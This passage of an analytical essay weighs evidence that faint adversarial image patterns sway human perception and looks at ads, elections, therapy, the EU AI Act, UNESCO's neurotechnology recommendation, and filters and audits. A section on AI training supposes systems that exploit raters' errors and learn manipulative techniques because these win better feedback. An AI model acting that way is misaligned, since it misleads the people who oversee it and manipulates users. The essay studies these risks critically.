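The best result in the JD.com test was a 6.86% increase in the click rate. If 2% of views of the old picture lead to a click, the company needs about 170,000 views of each version to detect an increase of that size. One person who saw 500 advertisements a day would take almost two years to supply both sets of views. If the new picture doubled the rate from 2% to 4%, about 1,100 views of each would be enough.

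A system can learn a person's strong tastes quickly, but not which of two nearly identical pictures works slightly better. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024) point out in *Regulating AI* that people differ in how long they must see an image to notice it and in which hidden cues affect them. They suggest that AI could adjust the viewing time and the cues for each user by trying many cues and collecting the reactions. However, one user would rarely supply enough reactions for the system to learn which weak cues work. The system could partly make up for this by pooling data from similar users, or by measuring how long users watch, which gives some information about every video rather than only the few that lead to a click.

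### Control of what the person sees

A platform already decides what appears on its users' screens, often for hours a day, and can show each user something different. It has much less control over the image that reaches the eye. In the monkey experiments, the animals kept their eyes on a dot, and the screen and its distance were known. Users look around, tilt their phones and turn down the brightness. The faint patterns of Veerabadran and colleagues still worked on home screens, but only weakly.

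Targeting particular neurons is harder because each change has to be ready before the eyes move. The program that Gaziv and colleagues used took about 5,000 steps per picture. The eyes typically rest on one spot for about 200 milliseconds, so a headset that used a tenth of that time to compute the change would have four microseconds per step. A network trained to produce the change in a single step might be fast enough, but it would have to be as precise as the 5,000-step search.

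### Ordinary viewing

The 1997 cartoon caused seizures in children who were watching television at home, so an image can have a strong effect outside the laboratory. The evidence is more mixed for perturbations that change how people categorise a picture. In the 2023 experiments, small biases remained when people had unlimited time. In the 2018 data, when neither answer was correct, Elsayed and colleagues found a significant bias towards the target class only when people answered quickly.

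The observers decided for themselves when to answer, so their response times don't establish that a little thought removes the bias. A pattern that looked convincing may have produced quick, confident answers, while a weak one may have made people hesitate. An experimenter would have to set the time at random to find out whether extra time helps.

Sohl-Dickstein's talk included a demonstration that made the effect look larger than it is. The audience saw two pictures and raised their hands for the one that looked more like a cat. The picture perturbed towards "cat" won by roughly 60 to 40, although no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. With only one pair of pictures, some people may have preferred the one on the right or copied their neighbours. Sohl-Dickstein told the audience that the controlled experiment found a bias of 2 to 3 percentage points with the same limit on pixel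 changes.

Patterns computed on robust networks have far larger effects, which persist when people look for longer. But the patterns visibly change the picture, so a manipulator using them would lose much of the secrecy.

### From perception to belief or action

The least evidence concerns the last step. The experiments with faint patterns tested only object categories, not trust or votes.

Even a small effect could decide a very close election. Suppose an election has a million voters, of whom 50,000 are undecided and would otherwise split evenly. If an altered photograph led 52% of them to choose one candidate, 1,000 people would change their vote and the margin would move by 2,000, or 0.2% of all votes. But this rough calculation assumes that each undecided voter chooses after a glance at one photograph. In a real campaign, voters would also see many other pictures and hear arguments,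 and the opponent could alter photographs too.

Research on subliminal messages, which are too brief or faint to notice, is a reason for caution. Zhong and colleagues recount James Vicary's famous 1957 claim that flashing "Eat popcorn" during films raised popcorn sales by 57.7%. Researchers have disputed that experiment ever since. In a later study, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but attempts to repeat the finding failed.

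In a 2010 experiment, students using a computer tutor did better at a puzzle when the program flashed the correct answer for 33 milliseconds. The students were already trying to find the answer, so the experiment does not show that a hidden message can make someone want something new.

Optimised advertisements do change behaviour, but through visible changes to layout, wording and content.

### Why ordinary persuasion may be easier

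A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that there is much danger. Faint patterns produce biases that show up only in averages over many forced choices, and a pattern tuned to one viewer may have little effect on another. Obvious changes, such as flattering light or smarter clothes, have much larger effects on what people choose, so a campaign that wants its candidate to look trustworthy can hire a good photographer instead.

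This is a convincing reply to the fear of hidden patterns in a politician's photograph, but a weaker one to Sohl-Dickstein, whose imagined system could use flattery, suspense, attractive faces or outrage. If ordinary persuasion is easier than hidden patterns, a system rewarded for people's responses will tend to use ordinary persuasion. Evidence for that version of the worry has to come from studies of whole feeds and conversations, since experiments on single images provide little evidence about it.

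Differences between people also make it harder to rule out danger, because a small average effect can hide a few strong reactions. A susceptibility as rare as photosensitive epilepsy would affect 1 person in 4,000, so an experiment with 390 people, the size of those in 2023, would have a 91% chance of including nobody who had it. There is no evidence that a still picture can overwhelm anyone's judgement, but studies of this size would probably miss an effect that rare.

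### Human judgement in AI training

Developers also make human judgement a target when they train AI systems on people's ratings or rely on people to check what the systems do. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that all current machine-learning systems are open to adversarial attack, and that this is a serious problem for existing proposals to make AI safe. Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, ask whether the people who rate and check these systems are vulnerable too. Human judgement may be reliable in familiar situations but go wrong in unfamiliar ones. A system that searches for whatever people approve of could then find cases where they approve of something bad.

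The earlier equation for encoding models, in which a prediction is the true response plus an error, needs one more term here. The score that a reward model gives to an output $x$ is

$$\hat R(x)=V(x)+h(x)+m(x)$$

where $V(x)$ is how highly the rater would judge the output after careful thought and with full information, $h(x)$ is the error in the rater's actual judgement, and $m(x)$ is the reward model's error in predicting that judgement. As before, a search raises whichever part is easiest to increase.

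Today's reward models for pictures make many errors that human raters don't, such as failing to penalise distortions. Developers can find these model errors, $m(x)$, by asking people to rate the new outputs. This won't reveal the raters' own errors, $h(x)$, if the new raters make the same mistakes. As reward models get better at predicting the raters, $m(x)$ shrinks, and a growing share of any remaining false gain comes from $h(x)$.

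People often disagree with their own earlier judgement, as Sohl-Dickstein did about the two hours on Twitter, and the later view can serve as a rough standard. This is a reply to the objection that people's values can't be mistaken if those values are the standard. The later view is less reliable if the system has changed the person's values in the meantime, because it may then be part of the damage.

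Unlike an ordinary image classifier, people can also defend themselves by noticing that a first impression conflicts with their reasoning and stopping to look again. Explicit reasoning has worked well in situations very unlike those in which humans evolved. However, people also reason their way towards conclusions they already like, and a system could search for arguments that are persuasive but wrong. The image experiments show small errors in perceptual judgements, but they provide little evidence on whether reasoning would protect people, because the participants weren't checking an argument or a piece of software.

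Elsayed and colleagues suggested that if people can be fooled too, security researchers should perhaps spend less effort on making every component robust and more on designing systems that stay secure despite unreliable components. Applied to human oversight, this would mean giving raters time, using several raters with different information, and testing results directly where possible. Averaging over many raters removes individual errors but not shared ones. Running a program, for instance, shows whether it works even if every rater liked the look of it.

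### Treatment and teaching

Precise control over neurons could also help people. Doctors and researchers can target neurons with implanted electrodes or pulses of light, but these methods are invasive and imprecise. Drugs can target only neurons that carry a suitable molecule. Gaziv and colleagues propose subtly changing what a person sees, using augmented-reality glasses or any other screen. The changes would shift activity in IT and perhaps, through its connections, in the amygdala or prefrontal cortex, while leaving normal vision almost undisturbed.

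The team calls this idea speculative. Doctors would have some advantages over a manipulator, because a willing patient can wear the device, sit through hours of calibration and report how it feels. But the monkey models relied on implanted electrodes. A treatment without surgery would need a model fitted to scans, or one that transfers from other brains, and both kinds are less precise so far. More activity in the amygdala also doesn't necessarily mean relief from anxiety or depression.

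A clinical trial could use the same control as the 2018 experiment. Every patient would wear the same glasses, but half would see the computed changes and half the same patterns turned upside down. Neither patients nor doctors would know who was in which group until the symptoms had been compared.

Teaching is a more realistic use for now, since beginners made gains with enhanced photographs of moths and medical images. Making images safer for photosensitive people is another, and it doesn't require a model of beliefs or emotions.

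### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban covers marketing or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

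The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list examples of subliminal techniques, including images flashed too briefly to notice and images hidden inside other pictures, which would seem to cover a faint adversarial pattern. The ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate people. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better human feedback in training. A company that only wanted its generator's images to get more clicks could therefore still break the law, although the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

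The conditions on behaviour and harm exclude most of the effects measured so far. The European Commission says a minor influence is not enough and requires a plausible causal link, judged partly by existing scientific knowledge. A regulator would struggle to establish that link for a pattern that shifts forced choices by two percentage points. The Commission also considers AI-personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The table applies the conditions to some examples.

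| Case | Likely result under Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|
| Images hidden in AI-made videos push viewers into ruinous loans | Banned |
| Faint patterns move shoppers from one soft drink to another | Not banned, because the harm is too small |
| A shop tunes honest, visible advertisements on clicks | Usually lawful persuasion |
| A feed tuned on viewing time makes some adults compulsive users | Depends on proof of impaired choice and serious harm |
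| A campaign secretly alters a candidate's photograph | Unclear, because the harm to each voter is hard to define |

Other rules fill some of these gaps. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains that an older EU directive on audiovisual media prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial messages without requiring proof of significant harm. That could cover the soft drinks but not the candidate. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Most adults who use a similar feed compulsively would have to rely on the general ban.

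Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a system's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory experiment on altered photographs is therefore exempt, but a trial on a platform's ordinary users may not be. Zhong and colleagues report that the European Parliament also wanted to exempt approved therapies that use subliminal techniques with the patient's specific consent. The final article has no such exemption, but a recital, an explanatory note that guides how courts read the law, protects lawful medical treatment.

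### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. According to a brochure published by three national commissions for UNESCO, the recommendation covers data from the nervous system and other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance.

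UNESCO's recommendation is not legally binding. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that it calls on governments to prohibit the use of neural data to manipulate people through recommender systems, limit its use for nudging, ban marketing to people while they sleep, and set rules for neuromarketing. The May 2025 draft, which The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes at length, also covered headsets and other devices that adjust what users experience to their detected mental state. It called on governments to forbid the use of such devices to modify behaviour in real time without the user's prior, free and informed consent.

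National laws based on that text would cover a headset that reads its wearer's eye movements and adjusts a video to keep them watching. They might not cover a feed tuned only on clicks, since it is unclear whether a click counts as data that reveals a mental state. It is also unclear whether they would cover an advertisement optimised in advance on a brain model such as TRIBE v2, because the advertiser measures nothing from the viewer. The draft's definition of neurotechnology included systems that directly "predict or modulate" the nervous system, so a regulator could argue that the model itself falls under the rules.

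### Filters and audits

A phone or browser could process every picture before showing it, to damage any faint pattern an attacker has added. Simple methods are less effective than they sound. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel value by 2, and a filter then rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 8. The shift pushes about a quarter of the values across a rounding boundary, which changes each of their rounded values by 8. The average shift is still about 2 in the direction the attacker wanted, so much of the pattern survives, with some noise added.

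Blurring works better against fine patterns. But an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the search, as Veerabadran and colleagues did with resizing and rotation. The patterns that survive would have to be coarser, which probably makes them easier to see, so the filter would still help. It would not remove a sunset added to a photograph of a house, or stop a feed from picking upsetting videos. In *Visual Persuasion*, an image editor that evened out lighting and backgrounds reduced people's preference for the optimised pictures, but few sellers or viewers would want it applied to every picture.

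Auditors could instead examine what a generator is rewarded for. They would need to know whether the score comes from ratings, clicks, sales or viewing time, and they could compare pictures made before and after tuning. Abdel Magid and colleagues found sexual and racial biases in some reward models this way, without a theory of how the pictures affect viewers.

A platform could measure the effects on viewers by keeping a random group of users on the untuned system and comparing the two groups over several months. Such a test could detect harm even if nobody understood the cause, provided the auditors measured the right outcomes, such as sleep, spending or whether people regret the time they spent. They would also have to look at more than averages. If one user in 4,000 began watching for five extra hours a day, average viewing time would rise by only 4.5 seconds a day.

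An audit of the generator alone would miss optimisation that happens outside it. A seller can make a thousand pictures with an ordinary, untuned generator, test them on customers and keep the one that gets the most clicks. The auditor would find nothing wrong with the generator, because the seller did the optimising by choosing among its pictures.
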